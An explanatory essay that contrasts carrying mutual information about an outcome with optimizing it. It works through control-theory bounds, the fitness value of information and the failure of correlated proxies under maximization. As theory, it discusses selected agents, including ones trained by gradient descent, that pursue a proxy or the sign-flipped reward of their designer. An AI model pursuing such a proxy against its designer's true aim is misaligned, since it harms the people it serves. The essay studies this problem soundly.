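# Mutual Information with a Target versus Optimizing a Proxy

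## What it means to carry information about an outcome, and what it means to optimize it

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much uncertainty about one variable falls when you learn the value of another. A system optimizes a variable when it reliably steers that variable toward a preferred range, from many starting points and despite disturbances. A system can carry information about an outcome without steering anything, and it can steer toward something other than what its information is about. People easily confuse the two because an animal or machine that is good at bringing about a result usually carries plenty of information about whatever affects that result.

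The difference matters in practice whenever a selection process has shaped an agent. A selection process keeps or strengthens some variants over others because of their results. For example, natural selection favors organisms by their fitness, meaning their expected contribution of descendants or gene copies to later generations. Training by gradient descent is also a selection process, which adjusts a neural network's numerical weights in small steps in whatever direction improves a score. The outcome that a selection process rewards is the true target. The resulting agent has a policy, a rule (possibly a random one) that turns its observations into actions. That policy may steer toward the true target or toward a proxy, which is some other quantity that was correlated with the true target in the selection setting, the range of circumstances in which the selection took place.

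### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find its value when the questions are chosen efficiently. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A marble that is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots has 4 bits, because halving the possibilities four times leaves one slot. A coin that always lands heads has 0 bits. In general, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each value x. An event with probability 0.9 has an entropy, written H(0.9), of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

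Now let someone learn a second variable, Y. Some uncertainty about X usually remains, and its average over the values of Y is the conditional entropy H(X|Y). Mutual information is the drop:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The mutual information between X and Y is zero exactly when they are independent. It can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so nothing can carry information about a quantity that never changes. An agent tracks a variable when its internal state or action carries information about that variable, whether or not the agent steers it.

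Suppose an agent chooses food by taste, and half of all foods are sweet. A sweet food is nourishing with probability 0.9, and any other food with probability 0.1. Half of all foods are therefore nourishing, so before tasting a food, the agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is nourishing. Tasting reduces this to H(0.9) = 0.469 bits, whether or not the food is sweet, so sweetness carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about nourishment. If the agent eats every sweet food and no others, its actions carry the same 0.531 bits, and an observer can learn that much about a food's nourishment by seeing whether the agent eats it.

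If the probabilities are reversed, so that sweet foods nourish with probability 0.1 and the others with probability 0.9, the mutual information is still 0.531 bits. But the agent still eats whatever is sweet, so it now chooses wrongly nine times in ten. A different agent that ate only foods that were not sweet would choose correctly nine times in ten with the same information. Mutual information measures how strongly the variables are related, regardless of which values anyone would prefer.

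*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) distinguishes mere statistical correlation between a system and its surroundings from the part of that correlation that helps the system stay in existence. The value of the information is the difference in the system's survival between the real case and one in which the correlation is scrambled. Birds that remember where they hid food would do badly if someone moved them to random forests, while rocks moved to random fields would last about as long as before. The value is negative for a mutant "anti-chemotactic" bacterium, which senses where food is and swims away from it.

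The same test works on the food example if we measure right choices instead of survival. If we shuffle the tastes among the foods so that sweetness no longer correlates with anything, the sweet-eater is right half the time. Compared with that baseline, the information raised the share of right choices by 40 percentage points in the original world and lowered it by 40 in the reversed world. Kolchinsky and Wolpert prove that, in general, correlation of this kind is necessary but not sufficient for useful information.

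### What counts as optimizing

No formula for optimization is as well established as Shannon's is for information. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives the most workable definition: an optimizing system is one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

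His simplest case is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess, computes the slope of an error function at that guess, moves the guess a little downhill and repeats. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the guess while the program is running, the next steps move the new value back toward 1.41421. Most software would crash or return a wrong answer if its data were changed this way. A crew building a house from a blueprint can also recover from interference. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it in the morning.

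Rolling billiard balls don't optimize, because if one is nudged, they come to rest somewhere else and have no tendency to return to the pattern they would have reached. A satellite doesn't optimize either, since after a push it follows a new orbit. Neither does a neural network that only recognizes faces in images, although its output may carry a great deal of information about who is in the picture.

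A bottle cap is a harder case because it keeps water molecules in a small region, which looks like hitting a small target. The AI researcher Daniel Filan used it as a counterexample to definitions that count any such narrowing as optimization. Flint's definition excludes it because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and nothing would bring back a molecule placed outside.

The definition admits some dull cases, such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. The ball qualifies only weakly, because it recovers from pushes but not from a fence across the slope. If we add a robot that lifts the ball over fences, the system recovers from far more. *Optimization* (2026), a reference entry last edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defines an optimization process as one that *searches* for actions and plans that it predicts will hit an otherwise improbable target.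 This would exclude the ball, because rolling downhill involves no search. *Defining optimization*, a research group's summary of the problem, reports that no formal definition has won acceptance. It also raises the worry that whatever a system ends up doing, someone can say afterward that it was optimizing for exactly that. Requiring recovery from disturbance is a fair answer, because anyone who says what a system is optimizing for must then predict what it would do after the next push.

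Ordinary talk of "an agent that optimizes" picks out one part of a system, but Flint's definition applies to the whole system, agent and surroundings together, and he doubts that one can always say which part does the optimizing. In Filan's example, a person working to make money would stop if their liver failed, yet it would be absurd to call the liver a money-maximizer. So a part isn't the optimizer just because the steering stops without it. A better sign is what Flint calls retargetability, where a small change to the part changes the target. A tiny change to the robot's memory makes it work just as hard to move the ball to a different place, but no small change to a liver gives its owner a new goal. When a small part of a system fixes the destination in this way, it is reasonable shorthand to call that part the agent and the destination its target.

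### Bits of optimization

The amount of optimization can also be measured in bits. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of the 16 slots in a box. Tipping the box on its side and shaking it moves the marble into one of the four slots along the bottom edge. This halves the number of possibilities twice, from 16 to four, which is two bits of optimization.

When outcomes have unequal probabilities, the count is replaced by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the distribution of outcomes with the optimizer at work to the distribution without it: Σ p_with(x) log₂ [p_with(x) / p_without(x)]. For the marble, this gives log₂ [(1/4) / (1/16)] = 2, matching the earlier count.

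Like mutual information, this version of the count doesn't distinguish making outcomes better from making them worse. An agent that tosses a coin over each food chooses correctly half the time. Compared with that agent, the sweet-eating agent raises the share of correct choices from 0.5 to 0.9 in the original world and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 in the reversed world. The divergence is 0.531 bits in both worlds.

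To tell these apart, the count needs a ranking of outcomes. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses one, counting the halvings needed to get from all the possible outcomes down to those at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two in eight are at least that good, so the achievement is worth 2 bits. The same post extends the measure to actions with uncertain results by averaging. With the coin-tosser as the baseline, choosing the right food scores 1 bit and choosing the wrong one scores 0. Unlike the unranked count, this measure falls when the agent does badly. The sweet-eater averages 0.9 bits in the original world and 0.1 in the reversed one, where the coin-tosser would average 0.5.

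To measure optimization in bits, the observer has to supply a ranking of outcomes and a default distribution that describes what would have happened otherwise. Both are hard to specify. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the default is practically the whole problem. Getting a taco takes little effort in Berkeley and a lot in a desert, and anyone who can already say how much less likely the taco is in the desert has done most of the measuring. The post tries to improve the measure by including *how much* better one outcome is than another, but in one attempt, adding an imaginary disaster with zero probability to the list of outcomes drives the score toward zero. So a figure in bits of optimization is meaningful only alongside its default distribution, and we can use it to tell whose interests the agent served only if someone has already fixed the ranking.

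### Three meanings of "information about the target"

The phrase "has information about its target" can mean three different things, and an agent can score high on one and zero on another.

The phrase may refer to information in the action about the state of the world beforehand. The 0.531 bits measured this kind of information, since the food was nourishing or not before the agent acted, and the action reflects which it was. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) call a general version of this quantity plasticity, meaning the most that an agent's observations can influence its actions across a given set of environments. An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity, no matter how good the results are.

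It may instead refer to information in the action about the *later* outcome. The general version of this is empowerment, the most that an agent's actions could influence what it observes afterward. Ordinary mutual information can't distinguish these two meanings, because I(X;Y) always equals I(Y;X), regardless of which variable influences the other. Abel and colleagues therefore build on directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. For two interleaved sequences, it is the sum, over every step, of what one sequence so far reveals about the next item in the other, beyond what the other's own past reveals. The directed information in the two directions adds up to the mutual information between the sequences.

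Abel and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can only watch, and it takes in the most information there. In the rightmost room, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse has the most control. They also prove that the two quantities have a joint upper limit over any given stretch of time, so no agent can maximize both at once.

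Under this second meaning, the number of bits in the food example depends on what counts as the later outcome. If the outcome is whether the agent chose rightly, the action carries 0 bits in both worlds. The agent is right nine times in ten in the original world and wrong nine times in ten in the reversed one, whether it eats or declines, so knowing its action doesn't change the odds that it chose rightly. If the outcome is whether the agent has been fed something nourishing, the action carries 0.758 bits in the original world and 0.052 in the reversed one, largely because an agent that declines its food is certain to go without. None of these numbers alone measures how well the agent is doing.

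Third, the agent's *objective* can carry information about the true objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model a designer with a true reward function r\*, which scores outcomes by what the designer really wants, and an agent that maximizes a proxy reward function r̂. They use the mutual information I(r\*; r̂) to measure how much the proxy conveys about the designer's wishes, and show that a designer who sends a fixed-length message must send at least that many bits. The measure is defined only relative to a range of aims the designer might have had. If sixteen aims are equally likely beforehand, an objective that identifies the real one carries 4 bits.

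Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether an agent's objective matches the designer's or opposes it. Marklund and colleagues mention an agent that maximizes −r\*, the designer's reward with its sign flipped. Anyone who knew that agent's objective could work out the designer's exactly, so the mutual information is as high as it can be. An agent needs very precise information about what the designer wants to make the outcome as bad as possible for them, and the results are typically far worse for the designer than if the agent had pursued an objective unrelated to r\*.

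### Thermometers and thermostats

Tracking an outcome and optimizing it can each occur without the other, and a one-bit system is enough to show this. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, describe a controller that faces a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. The controller reads the bit perfectly and flips it only if it is 1, so the bit always ends at 0. Two variations of this device are useful for comparison. One reads the bit and does nothing, and the other flips 0s instead of 1s.

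| Device | Information in the reading about the starting bit | Information in the reading about the final bit | Entropy of the final bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, does nothing | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Reads, flips a 1 (always ends at 0) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Reads, flips a 0 (always ends at 1) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The device in the top row is a thermometer in miniature. It carries all the information there is, before and after, and steers nothing. Touchette and Lloyd warn against mistaking this for control: a final state that someone could predict perfectly from the controller's reading may still vary as much as it ever did. The other two devices are perfect thermostats, and their readings carry no information about the final bit, because the final bit never varies. They also have identical numbers in every column while driving the bit to opposite ends. (How much a controller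 must take in to do its job is a question with exact answers, in theorems that Touchette and Lloyd helped to start.)

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, imagined testing two thermostatically controlled water-baths for a day and comparing their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record carries no information about the draughts and cold objects that disturbed it. Similarly, a passenger with a good pilot can't tell whether it is gusty outside. In Ashby's account, a good regulator blocks the flow of information from the disturbance to the thing it protects, though the regulator itself may need to take in a great deal of information. A fencer, for example, watches the opponent closely, and if the parries succeed, the fencer's blood volume stays much as it would have been without a duel.

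Because real controllers are imperfect, Kennaway simulated an imperfect one in *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015). Its output changes at a rate proportional to the gap between the controlled variable and a set point. The controlled variable is the sum of that output and a randomly drifting disturbance. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the controller held the variable close to the set point, and the disturbance varied about 23 times as much as the remaining error. The output's correlation with the controlled variable was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero, while its correlation with the disturbance was −0.999.

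Those are correlations, and as Kennaway points out, two variables can have zero correlation but nonzero mutual information. Under perfect control, though, the mutual information between the heater's output and the temperature is also zero, because a temperature that never changes has no entropy. Either way, an observer who looked for a thermostat's target by finding the variable its output tracks best would conclude that the target was the weather.

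A variable's stability is also not enough to show that something is optimizing it. A nail holds a plank in place without optimizing anything, and Ashby's tortoise shell protects the animal without taking in any information. A thermostat differs from a nail because it responds to disturbances, turning on the heat when an open window cools the room.

In a world where sweet foods usually nourish, selection for nourishment would favor the sweet-eating agent over a coin-tosser, and its record there fits three different explanations. It might have a fixed reflex to sugar. It might steer toward sweetness, going around fences to get it. Or it might steer toward nourishment and use sweetness as the best available clue. As long as the selection conditions last, its food choices and its 0.531 bits can be the same under all three. The explanations predict different choices once someone invents saccharin,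 or once the agent becomes good enough at finding sweetness to reach foods its ancestors never met. The Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the weakening or reversal of a proxy's link to the true target under that kind of pressure. We still need to explain why selection for one thing would produce an agent that pursues another, and how to detect this without waiting for the two to separate.

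## Proofs about how much information good control requires

An agent that controls its surroundings better than any fixed routine could must take in information about them, and several theorems set a minimum on how much. An agent can take in that much information and still not control its surroundings well.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

The theorem concerns three random variables. X is the state of the environment before the agent acts, A is the action, and Y is the state afterward. The probability of each Y given X and A is fixed, and the agent controls only its policy. Under a blind policy, the agent picks its action without regard to X, for example by always doing the same thing or by tossing a coin, so I(X;A) = 0. Under a sighted policy, the action depends on X, so I(X;A) > 0. Engineers call blind control open-loop and sighted control closed-loop.

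Control here means reducing entropy, and ΔH stands for the reduction, H(X) − H(Y). Touchette and Lloyd prove that

ΔH ≤ ΔH(best blind) + I(X;A)

where ΔH(best blind) is the largest reduction that any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution of X. This term allows for environments that settle down by themselves. If every state leads to the same Y whatever anyone does, entropy falls to zero and nobody needed to look at anything. Beyond what blind action can do, each bit of entropy reduction requires at least one bit of information.

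They first stated the bound in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, and their later proof is short enough to give in full. Suppose a sighted policy has just taken some action a. Because the policy depends on the state, a is evidence about X, whose distribution is now p(x|a) instead of p(x). From here on, the situation is the same as if a blind policy that always takes a had happened to face the starting distribution p(x|a). So the entropy can't fall by more than the best blind amount:

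H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ ΔH(best blind)

Averaging over actions gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − ΔH(best blind). Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about Y, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), and therefore H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − ΔH(best blind). Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information between X and A.

The following game gives a numerical example. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player then enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible.

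A blind player can do no better than to enter some fixed string other than 00000, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 in two cases out of 32, and its entropy is 4.94 bits, barely below the original 5. A player who sees the first bit can copy it and enter 1s for the rest, which lowers the entropy to 4.85 bits. Seeing more bits helps more:

| Bits seen | Entropy of the output | Reduction from 5 bits |
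|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

The limit of one bit of entropy removed per bit of information applies to the total, not to each additional bit. Adding the fifth bit removes another 2.83 bits of entropy, because the first four were of little use without it.

In this game ΔH(best blind) is 1 bit, much more than the 0.06 in the top row. The 1 bit comes from rigging the start so that the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal chances. Always entering 11111 then makes the output certain.

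An observer who sees only the states can use the theorem to infer a minimum for how much information a player's actions carry about the string. The player who sees four bits reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits, so the actions must carry at least 1.17 bits. This bound is weak, because they actually carry 4, but the observer can improve it by changing which strings the computer picks from. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, this player matches every time, the entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, and the minimum rises to 3.

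The theorem's baseline is the most entropy a blind policy could remove from any starting distribution. If the baseline used only the player's own starting distribution, the theorem would be false. Suppose a wrong guess made the computer output a random string other than 00000, and suppose the computer starts with one of two strings, equally likely. A player who sees which one it is gains 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind player is wrong half the time and raises the entropy by 2.48 bits. With that figure as the baseline, the theorem would rule out any final entropy below 2.48 bits, yet the sighted player reaches zero. The most entropy a blind player can remove from any start in this game is 0 bits, so the theorem correctly limits the sighted player to removing 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

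### Information that does no good

The converse of the theorem is false. A player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each, such as 10011 for 01100, never matches. The output is therefore always the string the computer picked, and it has the full 5 bits of entropy. The player's action carries 5 bits about X, the most possible, but the result is slightly worse than a fixed guess would produce.

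A controller can also waste information simply by overcorrecting. Touchette and Lloyd analyze a controller that takes a noisy measurement of an object's position and moves the object back by the measured amount. If the noise has the same variance as the position, the measurement carries half a bit of information about the position. Yet the final position is as uncertain as the initial one, because the controller has replaced the original error with the sensor's error. Moving the object by half the measured amount uses the same information but reduces the uncertainty by the full half bit.

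They also prove that if every available action changes entropy by the same amount, the controller turns all of its information into entropy reduction exactly when its action carries no information about the *final* state. The perfect thermostats described earlier are of this kind.

### Lower entropy is not a better outcome

A controller that wastes no information may still make the desired state less likely. Touchette and Lloyd return to the device that reads a random bit and flips it if it is 1, but let the sensor err with probability e. If the starting bit is a fair coin toss, the information taken in and the entropy removed both equal 1 − H(e). Error rates of 0.1 and 0.9 both give 0.531 bits, but the probability that the bit ends at 0 is 0.9 at the first rate and 0.1 at the second.

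John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, found a way to write down exactly what entropy leaves out. Take any utility function u, which scores each final state y. Turn the scores into a probability distribution M(y) = 2^u(y) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. M puts more probability on states with higher scores. Then expected utility splits into parts:

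E[u(Y)] = log₂ Z − H(Y) − D(Y‖M)

Here D(Y‖M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the actual outcomes from M, the same quantity used earlier to measure bits of optimization. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore minimizes the sum of the outcome's entropy and its divergence from a distribution that favors good outcomes. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem covers only the entropy term.

For the bit-flipping device, suppose a final 0 has a utility of 1 and a final 1 has a utility of 0. M then gives 0 a probability of 2/3 and 1 a probability of 1/3. A device that always ends at 0 and one that always ends at 1 both have an entropy of 0, but their divergences are 0.585 and 1.585 bits. The difference of one bit equals the difference in utility. Leaving the bit alone gives an entropy of 1 bit and a divergence of 0.085 bits. The sum, 1.085 bits, is lower than the total for the device that always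 ends at 1, and the expected utility is higher.

The theorem remains true if expected utility replaces entropy, but it becomes trivial because the bound holds even without the information term. Expected utility is an average over combinations of starting state and action, so some single combination gives the largest improvement. A blind policy that can choose its starting state can use that combination every time, so no sighted policy can beat it.

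Something similar can happen with entropy itself. Suppose someone must go out properly dressed on days when rain is as likely as not, and let Y be whether they are outside and properly dressed. Staying home every day makes Y completely certain, but the outcome is always bad. A blind policy can therefore remove the full bit of entropy, so the theorem requires no information from someone who goes out in the right clothes every day, even though that person needs to know the weather.

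### How much control a few bits can unlock

Wentworth also conjectured that observing n additional bits lets a system perform at most n additional bits of optimization. He measured optimization by how much someone could learn about the system's randomly assigned goal from the outcome. He then found a counterexample with help from commenters.

Suppose a communication channel can carry a million bits, but only if the sender includes the right 50-bit password, which is chosen at random. Otherwise the output is 0. A sender who doesn't know the password gets through about once in 2⁵⁰ tries, or roughly a billionth of a bit per message on average. A sender who has observed the password can transmit a million bits, so 50 bits of observation can add about a million bits of control.

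This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Suppose the same password operates a machine that erases a million random bits of memory. Someone who has seen the password can remove a million bits of entropy with 50 bits of information. But ΔH(best blind) already includes the case where the password is known beforehand and a fixed action erases everything, so that term accounts for the machine's contribution and is at least a million bits by itself.

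A different baseline gives a limit that is tight in this case. Wentworth's *Do-Divergence* gives a bound for Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens and closes a door between two halves of a container of gas, letting molecules through in one direction only, until they are all on one side. The post compares this demon with one that opens and closes the door just as often but without looking. It proves that the divergence between the two demons' distributions of outcomes is at most the mutual information between what the first demon observes and what it does.

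The proof first compares the full records of the sighted and blind demons, including observations, actions and outcomes. The records differ only in whether the actions depend on the observations, so the divergence between the records is exactly the mutual information. The proof then discards everything except the outcomes. Discarding data can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the outcomes is at most the mutual information.

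A molecule is equally likely to end up on either side with a blind demon, but certain to end up on the chosen side with a perfect sorter. Perfect sorting therefore doubles each molecule's probability of ending up on the chosen side, so sorting n molecules takes at least n bits. The demon needs to watch only a small area around the door, but over the course of the job its actions must reflect at least n bits of what it saw. This bound doesn't assume the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists usually explain the demon's failure to break that law by saying that storing information increases entropy, and they derive the size of the increase by assuming the law itself.

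The same measure gives a sensible answer for the password machine. An operator who knows the password makes erasure certain, whereas blind guessing causes it once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so the divergence is 50 bits, exactly the information in the password. Whether a little observation can produce a lot of optimization therefore depends on how optimization is measured. Fifty bits of information produce 50 bits of optimization if we count halvings of improbability, as in the definition of bits of optimization, but there is no fixed limit on how much of the world can change as a result.

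### Whether good control requires a model

Ashby gave a simpler limit in 1956, in the same book as the water-baths. His law of requisite variety applies when no single response leads two different disturbances to the same outcome. With 32 possible disturbances and four available responses, a regulator can't narrow the outcomes to fewer than eight. The entropy of the outcome is at least the entropy of the disturbances minus the entropy of the responses. This bound follows from the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, because under Ashby's condition blind action can't reduce entropy, and a response can't carry more information than its own entropy.

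In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, which proves a much weaker claim than its title suggests. It shows that, among the regulators that minimize the entropy of the outcome, the simplest ones respond to each state of the system without randomizing. Ashby and Conant call this fixed mapping from states to responses a model. By that definition, a device that gives the same response to every state also contains a model, if that response is the best one. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly, which removes most of the reason for having a model.

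Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives conditions under which a regulator must build an internal model. The regulator sees only partial data about the system, has to compress the data into a limited memory, and learns afterward which of many tasks it will face. If the tasks are varied enough, every difference in what the data imply about the system will matter for some task. The smallest memory that still allows the best response every time must then hold the full probability distribution over the system's states given the data. The regulator needs this model because its memory is limited and its possible tasks are varied. With one fixed task, it could discard everything that doesn't affect its response.

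The computer scientist Daniel Polani and his colleagues use the term relevant information for the least information such a regulator needs, which is the smallest I(X;A) among all policies that achieve the best possible expected utility. For example, a driver might be at any of 16 equally likely junctions and have to turn left at eight of them and right at the others. Knowing the location takes 4 bits, but the relevant information is 1 bit. If either turn works at every junction, the relevant information is zero, because the driver can choose a turn without knowing the location.

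*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a stronger result for agents that can pursue many goals. It considers an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which any state can be reached from any other. If an agent succeeds nearly as often as possible at a wide range of multi-step goals, its policy contains enough information to estimate the probability that a given action in a given state leads to any other state. These probabilities can be estimated by offering the agent a choice between two goals, such as making a certain transition occur at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which a competent agent switches between the goals indicates how likely the transition is. The estimates become more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often. There is no such guarantee for agents that consider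 only the next step.

In this theorem the agent receives its goals from outside, so recovering its world model doesn't show which goals it would pursue if left alone. Counting bits also does little to identify the goal of an agent that maximizes one fixed reward. Suppose every possible environment with n states and m actions is equally likely beforehand, and the reward depends on which states the agent reaches. By symmetry, each of the m actions is equally likely to be best in each state, so an optimal policy carries n log₂ m bits about the environment. With ten states and four actions, this is 20 bits, whether the agent maximizes a reward or its exact opposite.

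### Turning information into fitness

In one setting, the value of information to organisms can be measured exactly in descendants. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the mathematics in 1956 for a gambler who keeps reinvesting all his winnings. *The Physics of Life* (2025) credits him with the first derivation from information theory of bet-hedging, in which members of a lineage follow different strategies. In desert annuals, some seeds sprout after the first rain and others wait a year or more, so a single drought can't kill them all.

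*The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) replaces the gambler with a population of organisms. Each year the environment E is in some state e with probability p(e), and every organism faces the same state. Each organism must first develop into a form suited to one of the states. If its form matches that year's state, it leaves d(e) offspring. Otherwise it dies without any.

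Suppose a lineage puts a fraction x(e) of its members into the form for state e. In a year of that type, it multiplies by d(e)x(e). Because growth compounds from year to year, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average *logarithm* of growth:

g = Σ p(e) log₂ [d(e) x(e)]

A lineage that puts all its members into the form with the highest expected payoff does best on average in a single generation, but it goes extinct in the first year that doesn't suit that form.

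Adding and subtracting Σ p(e) log₂ p(e) splits the growth rate into three terms:

g = Σ p(e) log₂ d(e) − H(E) − D(p‖x)

The first term is the growth of a lineage that always matched the year, and the second is the growth lost by not knowing which kind of year is coming. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖x) = Σ p(e) log₂ [p(e)/x(e)] between the true probabilities and those the organism acts on. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. So if 70 percent of years are wet, the best lineage puts 70 percent of its members into the wet-year form, even if matching a dry year yields twice as many offspring as matching a wet one.

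Now add a cue C that every member can detect before developing. The same formula applies separately to each value of the cue, with the odds given that value in place of the overall odds. Averaged over the cue's values, the uncertainty term falls from H(E) to H(E|C). Compared with a lineage that ignores the cue and matches the overall odds,

growth gain = I(E;C) − average mismatch

The offspring numbers have dropped out. What remains is how much the cue conveys, minus a penalty for acting on the wrong odds.

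Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely and the cue is right 90 percent of the time. A lineage that puts 90 percent of its members into the form indicated by the cue has no mismatch and gains 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per generation, the same as for the sweet food. One bit of growth means doubling, so this lineage outgrows an uninformed one by a factor of 1.44 each generation, and by a factor of nearly 1,600 over 20 generations.

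Then the climate changes, and the cue is wrong 90 percent of the time. The mutual information is still 0.531 bits, as it was in the reversed food world. But if the organisms behave as before, they act as if the cue is right with probability 0.9, when the true probability is 0.1. The mismatch is 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.1) = 2.536 bits, and the gain is 0.531 − 2.536 = −2.005 bits. Each generation, the lineage shrinks to about a quarter of its size relative to one that ignores the cue.

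A change smaller than a complete reversal can also do harm. If the cue's reliability falls from 90 percent to below about 73 percent, the lineage with the old response does worse than one that ignores the cue. At the break-even point, the cue still carries 0.16 bits about the year, and a lineage with an updated response would benefit from all of it.

*Cues and the optimal timing of activities under environmental changes* examines the same problem for organisms that use a cue to time some activity, where fitness falls with the square of the timing error. Even with the best response to the cue, organisms lose fitness on average in proportion to the uncertainty that the cue leaves. After the environment changes, the population keeps its old response until it adapts or evolves, and in the meantime it loses additional fitness because its prediction is outdated.

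The mismatch term measures whether the organism's response suits the cue, which mutual information does not. Selection penalizes mismatch only in conditions that have already occurred.

### Where the fitness formula is exact

If the wrong form is fatal, the gain is exactly the mutual information minus the mismatch. In an earlier paper also called *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann show that the gain can also equal the mutual information when mistakes are survivable, provided the lineage responds in the best possible way. The two are equal only when the lineage does best by keeping some members in every form, both without the cue and after each value of it. Otherwise, the mutual information is an upper limit on the gain.

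If an organism of the wrong form leaves half as many offspring as one of the right form, hedging helps only when the probability of a wet year is between one third and two thirds. A cue that is right 60 percent of the time keeps the probability inside that range, and it adds all of the 0.029 bits it carries to growth. A cue that is right 90 percent of the time moves the probability outside the range, so the best response is for every member to take the indicated form. This cue carries 0.531 bits but adds only 0.315 to growth. Mistakes also do less harm here. If the cue reverses and the response stays the same, the lineage loses 0.485 bits per generation instead of 2.005.

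A cue can also be informative but have no value. If 80 percent of years are wet, the same organism does best with every member in the wet-year form. A cue that shifts the probability of a wet year to 70 percent in some years and 90 percent in others wouldn't change this, so a lineage that can detect it grows no faster than one that can't.

The case of two equally likely cue values shows why a perfect cue can't be worth more than its information. A lineage that can't detect the cue can still assign half its members at random to each of the two responses. Half of them will then respond as a fully informed lineage would, so the uninformed lineage's growth factor each generation is at least half the informed lineage's, and the cue is worth at most 1 bit.

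That limit depends on every organism receiving the same cue. Suppose instead that each organism observes the year for itself and is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. If they all follow their observations, 90 percent of the population matches the year every year, against 50 percent without any cue. The gain is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits, more than the 0.531 bits that any single organism has, because errors average out across the population. To compare growth with information in a real species, such as the bacteria whose information rates researchers have measured, one has to know whether individuals make their errors together or independently.

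The value of an additional bit can also depend on how much information the organism already has. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) models replicating individuals in a fluctuating environment. In this model, growth rises with mutual information as long as the overall frequencies of the environments and the individuals' states stay fixed. The first small amount of information raises growth a great deal, and each further amount adds less.

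### How much information selection can supply

Natural selection shapes how organisms respond to cues, but a lineage can gain only a limited amount of information this way. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, treats natural selection as a Maxwell's demon that sorts genomes instead of molecules. If a population starts with N variants in equal numbers and selection runs until only the fittest remains, the uncertainty about which variant a random member carries falls from log₂ N bits to zero. The lineage loses about N variants to gain those log₂ N bits, so gaining ten bits requires losing roughly a thousand variants.

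Krakauer's count has the same weakness as entropy reduction. In a small population, one variant can take over by luck, and the mix of variants then narrows by as many bits as it would under selection, even though the survivors contain no information about the environment. Hledík (2024), in *Genetic information and biological optimization*, avoids this by measuring how far evolution departs from what would happen without selection. He finds that population size and the variance in fitness mainly determine how quickly selection can accumulate information and how much of it survives mutation and chance. Larger populations maintain more information and reach higher fitness. Selection also favors ways of regulating genes that need less information for a given level of fitness, which is close to what one would choose using Polani's measure.

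Krakauer also argues that a genome can't hold more information about its environment than the selection pressures contain, however long selection continues, because selection doesn't act on anything else. Learning has an advantage over selection, since an animal can discard a bad hypothesis without dying. But the same limit applies, and what an animal learns from rewards can't be more complex than the reward signal.

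If a proxy such as sweetness always accompanied the true target in the setting where selection took place, selection provided no information about which of the two to pursue, no matter how many bits it provided about where to find them.

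## Proofs about what happens when a correlated proxy is maximized

A proxy can carry complete information about the target and still be terrible to maximize. The simplest example is the sign-flipped reward described earlier, where the proxy equals minus the target. This proxy determines the target exactly, but maximizing the proxy makes the target as low as possible.

Requiring a positive correlation rules out this case, but not others. Suppose 100 equally likely outcomes have values 1 through 100, and the proxy scores each at its true value, except that it swaps the scores of the best and the worst. This proxy carries all 6.64 bits of information about the target, and its correlation with the target is 0.88. Someone who sampled outcomes at random would think it an excellent measure, but picking the outcome with the highest score would yield the worst one.

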